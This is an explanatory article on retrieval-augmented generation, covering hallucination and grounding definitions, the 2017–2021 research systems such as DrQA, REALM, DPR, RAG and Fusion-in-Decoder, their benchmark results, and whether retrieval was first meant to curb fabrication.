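# Retrieval-augmented generation: from hallucination research to commercial answer engines

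## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and which problems does it address?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of building a question-answering system around a language model. The system first retrieves text relevant to the question, and the model then writes its answer with that text in its input. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and a working system. NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of computing that deals with human language. Many company chatbots now work this way, as do answer engines, which are search products that write an answer with links instead of only listing pages.

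### Writing from memory

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how probable each possible next word is (strictly, each next token, which may be only part of a word). It picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Developers set the weights by training the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, adjusting the weights after each prediction to make the correct word more likely. What the model retains from that text, such as the capital of France or the usual wording of a refund policy, is spread across the weights, and the model has no copy of the text to consult. Researchers call this parametric memory because weights are also known as parameters.

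Four weaknesses follow from relying on it alone.

The best-known problem is that models invent facts. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that next-word training directly encourages plausible text, though it also teaches a model a good deal about the world. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which announces a research paper of the same title, explains why this training produces some errors and not others. A model with enough text learns to spell because spelling follows consistent patterns, but a pet's birthday follows none. If the date appeared rarely or never in training, the model still computes probabilities for the next word and produces a date. When OpenAI's researchers asked a popular chatbot for the title of a dissertation by Adam Tauman Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, they got three different titles, all wrong. The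 paper argues that the training objectives would lead to errors even if the training text contained none.

A model can avoid inventing a fact by declining to answer when it lacks the information. OpenAI argues that common tests discourage this. A guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none, so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess.

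The next weakness is that a model's knowledge becomes outdated after training ends. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff for each model, which the documentation page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* defines as the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Anthropic released that model on September 1, 2026 with a cutoff of June 2026, so its knowledge was more than two months out of date at release. A newer model may not have newer knowledge. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* gave the same cutoff month for Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2. The page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of April 30, 2026, and separately lists web search and file search as tools that developers can connect to the model.

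Frequent retraining would shrink that gap, but the model would still lack documents that its developers never had. A firm's internal handbook and a patient's medical record, for example, are not normally in public training sets. The firm could train a model further on its own files, but it would have to repeat the training whenever a file changed. It would also lose control over who can see each file, because model weights have no access permissions, and a model trained on the salary spreadsheet may repeat it to anyone who asks.

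Finally, a model writing from its weights ordinarily cannot show where a claim came from, because nothing in its calculation links a sentence to the documents that taught the model to write it. If a user asks for a source, the model generates one in the same way as it generates everything else. It can therefore attach an invented citation to a correct answer, as *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) observes. *Cite Pretrain* and the earlier *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describe special training that lets a model cite its own training documents, by tying each fact to an identifier for the document that contains it. But most systems that give citations fetch the documents when the user asks the question.

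Lewis and colleagues opened their paper with much the same complaints. Models could not easily revise or expand their memory, gave little insight into their predictions and might hallucinate. They did not list private documents separately, but the difficulty of adding such documents to a model is one case of its memory being hard to expand.

### One question, with and without retrieval

Suppose that Tarnbrook, an invented online shop for camping gear, used to refund any unopened item within 30 days. On the first of last month, it cut the period to 14 days and began offering store credit up to day 60. A customer tells the shop's chatbot that she bought a tent 20 days ago and has not opened it, and asks whether she can still get her money back.

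If the shop has only connected a language model to its website, the model has just the customer's message and its parametric memory. It is likely to reply, "Yes, Tarnbrook accepts returns within 30 days, so you have ten days left." The 30 days may come from the old returns page, if that was in the training text, or from what shops often offer. Nobody can tell which from the reply, and the customer is about to pack up a tent for a refund she will not get. A more cautious model might answer that it has no access to the shop's current policy and that she should contact support. That answer is honest but doesn't help her, because she was already contacting support.

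Before a RAG system can answer its first question, software splits the shop's documents into passages, often about a paragraph each, and computes an embedding for each passage. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and the model that computes it is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. "Can I get my money back?" and "Refunds are available within 14 days" share no words, but their embeddings should be close. The software stores the passages and their embeddings in a searchable index, along with the page each passage came from.

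When the customer sends her question, the system goes through the following loop.

1. It computes an embedding for the question.
2. The retriever, the component that picks passages, compares this embedding with those in the index and returns the closest few.
3. The software assembles a prompt, the text that the model will actually receive. It contains the retrieved passages, the customer's question and an instruction such as "Answer only from these passages, and if they do not contain the answer, reply that you do not know."
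4. The generator, which is the language model, writes the answer by the usual word-by-word calculation, with the passages now part of the text that it continues.
5. The software adds a link to the page that the passage came from.

The comparison in step 2 is ordinary arithmetic. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. The question is (0.8, 0.1), the passage on refunds is (0.9, 0.2) and a passage on delivery charges is (0.1, 0.9). One common measure of closeness multiplies the numbers position by position and adds the results. The refund passage scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the delivery passage scores 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.17, so the retriever returns the refund passage first. A keyword search, a database query or a web search engine can also fetch passages, without using embeddings.

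With the new policy in its prompt, the model can write: "Tarnbrook gives refunds within 14 days, so the refund period for your tent has passed. You can still return it for store credit until day 60." A link to the returns page appears below the text.

The model's weights are the same in both cases. The shop changed the answer by editing a page and updating the index, without any training. This addresses the cutoff and the private document, provided that the index is current and the retriever finds the right passage. The link addresses provenance, at least partly. Because the software recorded where the passage came from, the link points to a page that exists, whereas a citation that a model writes from memory may be invented. However, the page may not support the sentence above the link.

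Of the weaknesses that retrieval-augmented generation addresses, made-up content is the one it is least certain to fix. The generator still produces probable words one after another. A relevant passage in the prompt makes the right words much more probable, but the instruction to use only the retrieved passages is also just text in the prompt, so the generator may not follow it, and nothing in the basic loop checks the answer against the passages.

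### Hallucination, grounding, factuality and faithfulness

"Hallucination" has had more than one meaning. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to research on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Research on summaries used it in a similar way. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), a summary contains a hallucination if the source document doesn't support some part of it, even if that part is true. The paper calls correct information that is missing from the document a "factual hallucination". As chatbots began to answer questions without a source document, the meaning shifted towards false output, and OpenAI's post defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models".

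Liu and colleagues use an example to show how much these usages differ. A model receives a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might count this reply as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might not, because the reply is true.

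In the broad sense, a hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is either false or unsupported by its sources. This definition is convenient for general discussion but poor for counting, since a report that some method cuts hallucinations by 40 percent means little unless readers know whether the count covers false statements, unsupported ones, or both.

An answer is factual if it is true, and faithful if its content matches that of its sources, whatever their quality. Lewis and colleagues counted a statement as factual if trusted external sources could corroborate it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, likewise divides hallucinations into failures of factuality and failures of faithfulness.

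Tarnbrook's chatbot can fail at faithfulness or factuality alone. Suppose someone updated the returns policy on the website but forgot to delete the old one from the index. The retriever finds the old text, and the chatbot tells the customer that she has 30 days and links to the old policy. This answer is faithful to its source but false. Now suppose the retriever returns only the page on delivery charges, and the model writes "14 days" anyway because many shops use that period. The answer happens to be right, but it isn't faithful, and a customer who follows the link will find nothing about refunds.

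Grounding means tying an answer to identifiable source text. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) offers a simple test for it. A sentence passes if an ordinary reader would agree with it once "According to" and the source's name are added to the front. The source need not contain the sentence word for word. In the paper's example, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth as February 25, 1943 and dates his first solo album to November 1968. A reader can agree that, according to the passage, Harrison was 25 when the album came out. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left the source's accuracy to be judged separately, so the chatbot's answer from Tarnbrook's outdated policy would pass.

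Researchers disagree about how strictly to demand grounding. Jacovi and colleagues fail a whole response if a single informative claim in it lacks support in the prompt. Maynez and colleagues held that a summary may add outside knowledge if the addition is true and improves the summary. If Tarnbrook's chatbot mentions that card refunds usually take a few days to arrive, and no page on the site includes this, the remark is an error under the stricter rule, even though most customers would find it helpful.

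The same choice arises when a source and the model's memory conflict. A shop wants the model to follow the retrieved page, since the design is meant to let this month's 14 days override last year's 30. But always following the source gives odd results when the source is wrong. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) imagine a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. By their definition, a model that reads it and answers "Paris" has hallucinated, because it contradicted the text the user asked about. They do not count it as a hallucination when a model whose training ended in 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Games, because that answer, though out of date, agrees with its training data.

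### From 2020 to late 2026

In 2020, Google published a version of the idea called REALM, and Facebook and its university partners published the one that gave RAG its name. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Cheng, Luo et al., 2025) reports that research on the method grew very quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and in May 2024 Google began showing users across the United States AI Overviews, which are written answers above its list of links. Meanwhile, companies were connecting models to their own documents, much as Tarnbrook did. Developers then let the model do more of the searching, as a search agent that decides what to look for, reads the results and searches again before it answers. By November 2026, a new survey of the field was titled *Retrieval-Augmented Generation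 in the Agentic Era* (2026).

Over those six years RAG, which its inventors presented partly as a remedy for unreliable memory, became a standard component of commercial products. In the Tarnbrook example, retrieval made the chatbot's answer true and also made the chatbot worth putting on the shop's website, which hints at why truthfulness and commercial value are hard to separate. A capability spillover occurs when work done for safety or truthfulness leads to a gain in what AI systems can do, or in what companies can sell them to do. Whether RAG is an example depends partly on motives, since some of the early researchers may have wanted better scores on question-answering tests more than they wanted fewer fabrications. It also depends on how accurate the resulting products are. Did research meant to make language models more factual mainly widen the range of things that companies could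 deploy them to do?

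## How did the 2020 systems work, and what did they improve?

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering a factual question without being told which document contains the answer. By 2017, programs could search Wikipedia and copy an answer from it. Over the next three years, researchers worked out how to train the search itself, and programs began to write their answers instead of copying them. The system that gave RAG its name combined trained search with written answers.

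### From keyword search to trained search

*Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) described a system called DrQA. A keyword search ranked about five million Wikipedia articles by the words they shared with the question, giving more weight to rarer words, and returned the top five. A neural network called the reader then marked the stretch of text in those articles that was most likely to be the answer.

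Given the right paragraph, DrQA's reader got 69.5% of the questions in one test exactly right. When DrQA had to find the text in Wikipedia itself, the figure fell to 27.1%. This was partly because of the search, since the top five articles contained the answer for only 77.8% of the questions. The reader also did worse with longer texts, scoring 49.4% when given the correct article but not the paragraph. And the test was a little unfair, because its writers had composed each question while looking at a paragraph, and some questions made little sense without it.

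A keyword search follows fixed rules, so it cannot improve when the system gets an answer wrong. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) replaced it with a search that could be trained. The paper's system, ORQA, used Google's language model BERT to turn questions and passages into lists of numbers called embeddings. Training was hard to start. An untrained retriever picks more or less at random from 13 million passages, almost none of which contain the answer, so it has little to learn from.

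Lee and colleagues therefore started with a practice task, training the retriever to pick the passage that a sentence had been taken from. In their example, the sentence describes animals that are slower than horses but have the stamina to outrun predators. The retriever has to match it with a passage on zebras, although the sentence never mentions them. In one in ten cases, they left the sentence in the passage so that the retriever would also learn to use shared words as a clue.

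ORQA beat BM25, the standard keyword-ranking formula, on questions from people who wanted to know the answer, but lost to it on two sets of questions whose writers already knew the answer. Such questions tend to contain many hints, and those in one of the sets reuse much of the source's wording, which helps keyword search.

*REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduced retrieval into pre-training, when a model learns from general text before it is trained for a particular task. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) counts REALM among the first systems to do this. The training software blanked out a name or a date in a sentence, the retriever fetched passages, and the model filled in the blank. If a passage made the correct word more probable than the retrieved passages did on average, training raised that passage's score.

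One example sentence says that an equilateral triangle is easy to construct with a straightedge and compass because 3 is a "___ prime", where the missing word is "Fermat". Without retrieval, BERT assigned that word a probability of about one in 90 trillion. REALM retrieved passages that included one on the Fermat prime 257, and assigned the word a probability of 0.129.

This training took a lot of computation. Each adjustment to the network that embeds passages makes the stored embeddings slightly out of date, so Google ran a second job in parallel that rebuilt the whole index about every 500 training steps. When the researchers rebuilt the index one-thirtieth as often, accuracy on their development questions dropped from 38.2% to 28.7%.

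Two months later, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, showed that a good retriever did not need this extra pre-training. They took two BERT networks, one for questions and one for passages, and trained them on questions paired with passages that answer them. For each question, the wrong choices were the passages paired with other questions in the same batch, plus a harder one that BM25 ranked highly but that did not contain the answer. A thousand training examples were enough to beat BM25. The trained retriever could match a question about the "bad guy" in The Lord of the Rings with a passage about the "villain Sauron".

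With the full training set, Dense Passage Retriever found the answer in its top 20 passages for 78.4% of one set of test questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever* (2021) confirmed the first figure but got 62.9% from BM25, so the advantage was smaller than first reported. The replication also found that the original paper had understated the value of combining the two methods. Embedding models have improved since then. In *The Fusion Tax* (2026), a 2025 model scores 0.892 on a ranking test built from coronavirus research, compared with 0.656 for BM25.

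### The parts of the RAG system

Lewis and colleagues reused this retriever almost unchanged, and three of them had worked on it. They split the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21 million passages of 100 words each and computed an embedding of 768 numbers for each passage. The resulting index held about 16 billion numbers and needed roughly 100 gigabytes of memory until the team compressed it to 36.

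Building such an index was slow. Karpukhin and colleagues needed 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors to compute the embeddings and another 8.5 hours to organise them for searching, while a keyword index of the same text took about half an hour.

Comparing a question with 21 million embeddings one at a time would also be slow. The software instead links each embedding to others near it, and a search moves from neighbour to neighbour towards the question. This can occasionally miss the closest passage, but it let Karpukhin and colleagues' server handle 995 questions a second.

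The score of a passage is the dot product of its embedding and the question's embedding, which is the multiply-and-add calculation from the Tarnbrook example. The system then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If x is the question, z is a passage, and q(x) and d(z) are their embeddings, then:

P(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) )

The system computes each passage's weight by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of its score, then dividing by the sum of these values across the retrieved passages. The weights depend only on the differences between scores. Two passages that score 10.85 and 10.00 get weights of about 0.7 and 0.3.

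The generator was BART-large, a language model with about 400 million parameters that Facebook had trained to repair damaged text. It received a retrieved passage and the question, joined end to end.

The generator received only one passage at a time, however. This is the main difference from the loop in the Tarnbrook example, where all the passages go into a single prompt. With ten retrieved passages, the generator calculated probabilities ten times, once for each passage, and the system then had to merge the ten sets.

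### Two ways to combine passages

Lewis and colleagues tried two ways of merging them. RAG-Sequence treats a single passage as the basis for the whole answer. For each passage, it multiplies the probabilities of all the answer's tokens, and it then takes the weighted average of these products:

P(y | x) ≈ Σ P(z | x) · ∏ P(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here y is the answer and yᵢ is its i-th token. The sign ∏ means multiplying over the tokens, and Σ means adding over the retrieved passages.

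RAG-Token takes the weighted average first, separately for each token, and multiplies afterwards:

P(y | x) ≈ ∏ [ Σ P(z | x) · P(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) ]

Suppose the system has retrieved two passages with weights 0.7 and 0.3, and a possible answer has two tokens. Given the first passage, the generator assigns these tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. Given the second, it assigns them 0.1 and 0.9. Each passage therefore supports only one of the two tokens.

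RAG-Sequence computes 0.7 × (0.9 × 0.2) + 0.3 × (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.126 + 0.027 = 0.153.

RAG-Token computes (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) × (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.66 × 0.41 ≈ 0.271.

RAG-Token makes the answer almost twice as probable as RAG-Sequence does, because it can rely on the first passage for the first token and the second passage for the second. RAG-Sequence has to generate the entire answer from each passage separately, and in this example neither passage supports the whole answer.

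The order reverses when one passage supports the whole answer. If each token has a probability of 0.9 given the first passage and 0.1 given the second, RAG-Sequence gives the answer a probability of 0.57 and RAG-Token gives it about 0.44. The results loosely fit this pattern. RAG-Sequence was slightly ahead on two of the three short-answer question sets that the paper compares on a single split, and RAG-Token was better at writing quiz clues that combine two facts.

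One of those clues, about Ernest Hemingway, named two of his novels, each mentioned in a different retrieved passage. The researchers tracked how much each passage contributed to each token. The passage on *The Sun Also Rises* contributed most when the generator wrote "Sun", and the passage on *A Farewell to Arms* did when it began that title. After the first token of each title, the passages hardly differed in influence. When the researchers gave BART the opening words "The Sun" without any passage, it completed the title. Retrieval had therefore supplied a cue, and the rest of the title came from parametric memory, so even a correct answer from a RAG system may contain words that depend little on the passages.

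### Training without labelled passages

RAG was trained on questions and answers, with no indication of which passage was the right one, although Karpukhin and colleagues had already trained its retriever on labelled passages for two of the question sets. Training adjusted the system to make the correct answers more probable, and this also taught the retriever which passages to rank highly.

Guu and colleagues worked out the size of the effect for REALM, and the same formula holds for RAG-Sequence. Training pushes a passage's score up or down in proportion to:

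r(z) = [ P(y | x, z) / P(y | x) − 1 ] · P(z | x)

In the worked example, the correct answer has a probability of 0.18 given the first passage, 0.09 given the second, and 0.153 overall. For the first passage, r is (0.18 / 0.153 − 1) × 0.7, or about +0.12. For the second, it is about −0.12. The retriever learns to give the first passage a higher score, although no label marks it as the better one.

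Lewis and colleagues avoided REALM's constant re-indexing by training only the question encoder and BART, not the passage encoder. The 21 million passage embeddings stayed fixed, and the system learned to place questions nearer to the useful ones. The team found that this was enough for strong results. Siriwardhana, Weerasekera and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-tune the Entire RAG Architecture (including DPR retriever) for Question-Answering*, trained the passage encoder as well and got better answers. *Improving the Domain Adaptation of Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Models* (2022) argues for this approach when a system has to work with specialised documents instead of Wikipedia.

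Joint training could also fail outright. In early experiments on tasks such as story writing, the retriever learned to return the same passages for every input. The generator then learned to ignore them, and the system performed no better than BART alone. Lewis and colleagues suggested that such tasks may depend less on facts, which leaves the retriever with little to learn from.

### The question-answering scores

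The models behind these scores were tiny by present standards, so the scores are now useful mostly for comparing the designs.

The main test was Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with short answers that annotators found in Wikipedia. An answer counts as correct only if it matches a listed answer exactly, apart from details such as capitalization and punctuation. The most informative comparison was with T5-11B, a Google model with 11 billion parameters that answered from parametric memory alone. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) compared this to taking a closed-book exam.

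| System | How it finds information | How it answers | Exact match on Natural Questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 with a BERT reader | Keyword search | Copies | 26.5 |
| ORQA | Trained search | Copies | 33.3 |
| T5-11B | Parametric memory only | Writes | 34.5 |
| REALM | Trained search | Copies | 40.4 |
| Dense Passage Retrieval | Trained search | Copies | 41.5 |
| RAG-Token | Trained search | Writes | 44.1 |
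| RAG-Sequence | Trained search | Writes | 44.5 |

RAG-Sequence beat T5-11B by ten points with about a seventeenth as many parameters (626 million). That count somewhat understates RAG's size because it leaves out the 100-gigabyte index. A later version of the T5 paper gives T5-11B a score of 32.6, which makes the gap slightly wider. In Lewis and colleagues' comparison, an extra round of pre-training on names and dates raised T5-11B's score to 36.6.

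Exact matching was also a crude measure. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 of T5's answers that the software had marked wrong and found that only 62% were actually wrong. For a question about where the United States launches space shuttles from, T5's answer was a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center, but the only listed answer was "florida". They expected this problem to be smaller for systems that look things up, so part of RAG's lead may come from the marking.

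T5 and BART are different models, which further complicates the comparison. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) provides a cleaner comparison using BART-large, the same generator that RAG uses. BART-large scored 26.5 on Natural Questions when trained to answer without retrieval, so adding retrieval raised the score by 18 points.

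They also found that about a third of the test questions had a near-duplicate in the training set, often differing by only a word or two. On these repeats, RAG scored only slightly higher than BART, 70.7 to 67.6. On new questions whose answers never appeared in the training set, BART scored 0.8 and RAG 24.8. Retrieval helped most where the generator could not have learned the answer from its training questions. But 24.8 is well below RAG's overall score of 44.5, and it is probably the better guide to how the system would have handled unfamiliar questions.

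Lewis and colleagues then tested which parts of their system mattered. On the development questions, which researchers use for checks during a project, the full RAG-Sequence system scored 44.0. It scored 41.2 when they froze the retriever and trained only the generator, and 31.8 when they replaced the retriever with BM25. So most of the benefit came from starting with a good trained retriever, and joint training added a smaller amount. The comparison favoured the trained retriever, because it had already been trained on questions from the same dataset.

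BM25 did better than RAG's own retriever on one task, FEVER, in which a system decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or has too little information. RAG got 75.1% of the development claims right with BM25, against 74.5% with its own retriever. FEVER claims are full of names, which keyword search handles well. On the FEVER test set, RAG with its own retriever scored 72.5%, compared with 64.0% for BART. The best specialised system reached 76.8%, but unlike RAG, it was trained on labelled evidence.

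### Was the output more factual?

A higher score on short questions shows that a system knows or finds more, but it is weaker evidence that the system fabricates less, because lucky guesses also score. Lewis and colleagues tested factuality more directly by having models write clues for given answers in the style of *Jeopardy!*, the American quiz show in which contestants hear a fact and must name the thing it describes. For "Washington", BART on its own incorrectly wrote that this state has the most counties in the country, while RAG-Token correctly wrote that it is the only state named for a president.

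Human evaluators compared 452 pairs of clues without knowing which clue in each pair came from BART and which came from RAG-Token. The researchers encouraged the evaluators to look things up online.

| Verdict on factuality | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| RAG better | 42.7% |
| BART better | 7.1% |
| Both good | 11.7% |
| Both poor | 17.7% |
| No majority among evaluators | 20.8% |

When the evaluators preferred one clue, they chose RAG's six times as often as the other system's. Both systems used the same generator, so retrieval is the likely reason. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that retrieval reduced false statements.

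The result doesn't give an error rate, though. "RAG better" means only that RAG's clue was the more factual of the two, not that it was entirely correct, and both clues were poor in more than a sixth of the pairs. The paper also reports that RAG hallucinated less than BART when it answered questions in full sentences, but the researchers based that finding on their reading of the outputs, not on a count of hallucinations.

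### Swapping the index

Lewis and colleagues also tested whether they could update the system without retraining it. They built a second index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and listed 82 world leaders' posts whose holders had changed between then and December 2018. They then put questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" to the same model with each index.

| | Correct for leaders in 2016 | Correct for leaders in 2018 |
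|---|---|---|
| 2016 index | 70% | 4% |
| 2018 index | 12% | 68% |

The model's answers changed with the version of Wikipedia in its index, an early form of the Tarnbrook result. If the model had been answering from its weights, changing the index would have made little difference.

In 2022, researchers repeated the test with Atlas, a retrieval system from Facebook's parent company, using a broader set of facts, such as which club a footballer plays for. When they replaced its 2017 index with one from 2020, its accuracy on the 2020 answers rose to 53.1%, close to its earlier accuracy on the 2017 answers. A T5 model without retrieval scored 3.6% on the 2020 answers, even after training on examples from that year.

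Questions about heads of state are easy, however, because the answers appear plainly in many places on Wikipedia. *SituatedQA* (2021) looked at ordinary questions whose answers had changed since 2018. Updating the documents corrected some answers, but large gains came only after further training on newer questions and answers.

A system that relies on its index will also repeat outdated information from it. The 4% in the table comes from a model with outdated documents, and more capable models have the same weakness. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models from 2024 and found that an outdated document could make a model wrongly answer a question it had answered correctly without retrieval. The effect was stronger when the prompt told the model to follow the document.

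### Right answers without a source

When none of the passages RAG retrieved contained the answer to a question in the Natural Questions dataset, it still answered correctly 11.8% of the time. A system that can only copy answers from the retrieved passages would score zero on these questions.

Lewis and colleagues presented this as an advantage of writing answers over copying them, and on a question-answering test it is. Some of the correct answers may have come from passages that contained clues but not the exact words. In other cases the generator relied on parametric memory, as it did with the Hemingway titles. The paper does not report separate figures for the two.

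The flexibility that raised RAG's score also let it answer from memory without evidence, which is a problem for a user who wants to check the answer. A correct answer produced this way is ungrounded, like the Tarnbrook chatbot's lucky "14 days", and the user can't distinguish it from a wrong one produced in the same way. Because the training examples taught the system to answer every question, with no option to abstain, it gave answers that the test marked wrong for the other 88.2% of these questions.

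### Fusion-in-Decoder

A variant called Fusion-in-Decoder soon outperformed RAG. *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) introduced it in July 2020 and reported a score of 51.4 on Natural Questions.

Fusion-in-Decoder takes its name from the two-part design of models such as BART and T5, in which an encoder turns the input into numbers and a decoder writes the output from them. The encoder processes each passage separately, paired with the question. The software then joins the results, and the decoder uses them all at once as it writes. This lets Fusion-in-Decoder combine evidence from several passages before it computes any probabilities, whereas RAG's generator processes one passage at a time and the system averages the resulting probabilities.

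Encoding the passages separately also reduces computation. In the encoder, every token interacts with every other token in the same input, so doubling an input's length roughly quadruples the work of computing these interactions. Doubling the number of separately encoded passages only doubles it. Izacard and Grave could therefore use 100 passages per question. Going from 10 passages to 100 raised accuracy on Natural Questions by 3.5 points, whereas most systems that copied their answers stopped improving at 10 to 20 passages.

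In Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel's analysis, Fusion-in-Decoder also did better on questions whose answers never appeared in training, scoring 34.5, about ten points more than RAG. Izacard and Grave achieved this without jointly training the retriever and generator, a central feature of both REALM and RAG.

A current chatbot that receives all its passages in one prompt, as in the Tarnbrook example, also combines them while it writes. In that respect, it works more like Fusion-in-Decoder than like the original 2020 RAG system.

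## Was retrieval introduced to stop models making things up?

A popular account of RAG, that researchers added retrieval to stop language models inventing facts, fairly describes some work from 2021. It is less accurate for the 2020 paper that named the method, and it can't be right about the question-answering systems that came before.

DrQA, ORQA and REALM all copied their answers from Wikipedia. They often copied the wrong phrase, but they couldn't make one up, so their designers used retrieval to find answers rather than to prevent fabrication. Lewis and colleagues built RAG to write its answers instead of copying them, which made invented answers possible. Compared with DrQA, RAG added the ability to write. It looks like a remedy for hallucination only when compared with BART, which wrote without looking anything up.

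### Grounding and question answering

In *RAG Inventor Talks Agents, Grounded AI, and Enterprise Impact*, a 2025 podcast interview from the venture capital firm Madrona, RAG paper co-author Douwe Kiela described how the project began. His doctoral research was on grounding, which at the time meant understanding language in relation to something outside it. On this view, a program that had only sentences containing the word "cat" would understand the word better if it also had pictures of cats. Kiela and his student Ethan Perez wondered whether they could ground language in other text instead of images. Wikipedia was the obvious choice because they could treat it as more or less true.

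They then found that Sebastian Riedel and Patrick Lewis, in London, were already working on open-domain question answering, and the two groups teamed up. Kiela also credits luck, because colleagues at Facebook had built FAISS, software for searching very large collections of embeddings, and the team could pass the search results straight to a model that wrote answers.

Kiela did not mention hallucination in this account. When the interviewer asked whether outdated knowledge had been part of the motivation, citing models that had never heard of Covid-19, Kiela agreed that it had. The 2020 paper supports him. Its abstract lists updating a model's knowledge among the open problems, and the team tested this by swapping one version of Wikipedia for another. Kiela's answer is not strong evidence by itself, because he was responding to a leading question five years later and has since co-founded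 Contextual AI, which sells RAG systems.

The abstract begins with the performance of language models, which had trouble using the knowledge in their weights and so did worse than specialised systems on tasks that required a lot of knowledge. Hallucination first comes up in the introduction, as the last of three weaknesses, after memory that is hard to revise and answers that are hard to explain. Lewis and colleagues then argued that retrieval could address "some of these issues", because people can edit the stored text and inspect what the system looked up. Both reasons concern the first two weaknesses. They did not argue there that retrieval would reduce fabrication, although they later had people compare the factuality of the system's quiz clues.

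The researchers made a stronger claim in the paper's Broader Impact section, where they wrote that grounding in Wikipedia makes RAG hallucinate less. They also suggested that RAG could help people do their jobs more effectively. The section is weak evidence of why they built RAG, but better evidence of what they thought it was good for. NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, required a statement of this kind with every submission in 2020 and told researchers to discuss both good and bad outcomes, as *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) explains. The team therefore had to list benefits whether or not those benefits had motivated the work.

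Riedel, Lewis and their co-author Aleksandra Piktus had more freedom in Facebook AI's public announcement of the system, *Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2020). They wrote that its "true strength lies in its flexibility", since developers could change the information it used by swapping its documents, without paying to retrain it. They released the code through a popular open-source library and promised that engineers could use it with five lines of their own code. The post describes the system's quiz clues as more factual than those of comparable models, but does not use the word "hallucination". Publicity of this kind tends to favour convenience over caution, but the word's absence would still be strange if reducing fabrication had been the main purpose.

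### Chatbots that made things up

Fabrication was a more pressing problem for chatbot researchers. A quiz question has a short answer that researchers can mark, whereas a chatbot has to keep saying interesting things about a topic such as Elvis Presley. Some of these researchers had tried retrieval before 2020 to make replies more factual, and Lewis and colleagues cited their work.

*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, by Shuster, Poff and colleagues, addressed the problem directly in April 2021, eleven months after the RAG paper. The team, which included Kiela, also worked at Facebook. Their first example came from GPT-3, then OpenAI's large language model. Asked about Kyunghyun Cho, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, it called him a former Go champion, among other things. Cho told the researchers which statements were false.

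The team built several chatbots on BART-large, the generator that RAG had used. One relied on its training alone, and the rest retrieved passages from Wikipedia. The test conversations came from Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of chats between two people, one of whom could look things up. Each chatbot took that person's place and wrote the next reply.

For the human evaluation, researchers from the team's own lab rated 100 responses about topics that did not appear in the training conversations. They marked whether each response made sense, whether it was engaging, whether it contained some correct knowledge, and whether it contained a hallucination. They counted a response as containing a hallucination if any part of it was factually incorrect or mixed up different ideas, so one wrong date was enough.

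| System | Passages retrieved | Hallucination | Some correct knowledge | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | None | 68.2% | 34.1% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 94.9% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% | 81.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

FiD-RAG combines a retriever trained in the RAG system with Fusion-in-Decoder's method of reading passages. With five passages, it hallucinated 7.9% of the time, compared with 9.6% for RAG-Sequence and 68% for BART-large. The sample is too small for the difference between FiD-RAG and RAG-Sequence to mean much, but chance is very unlikely to explain why both hallucinated so much less than BART-large.

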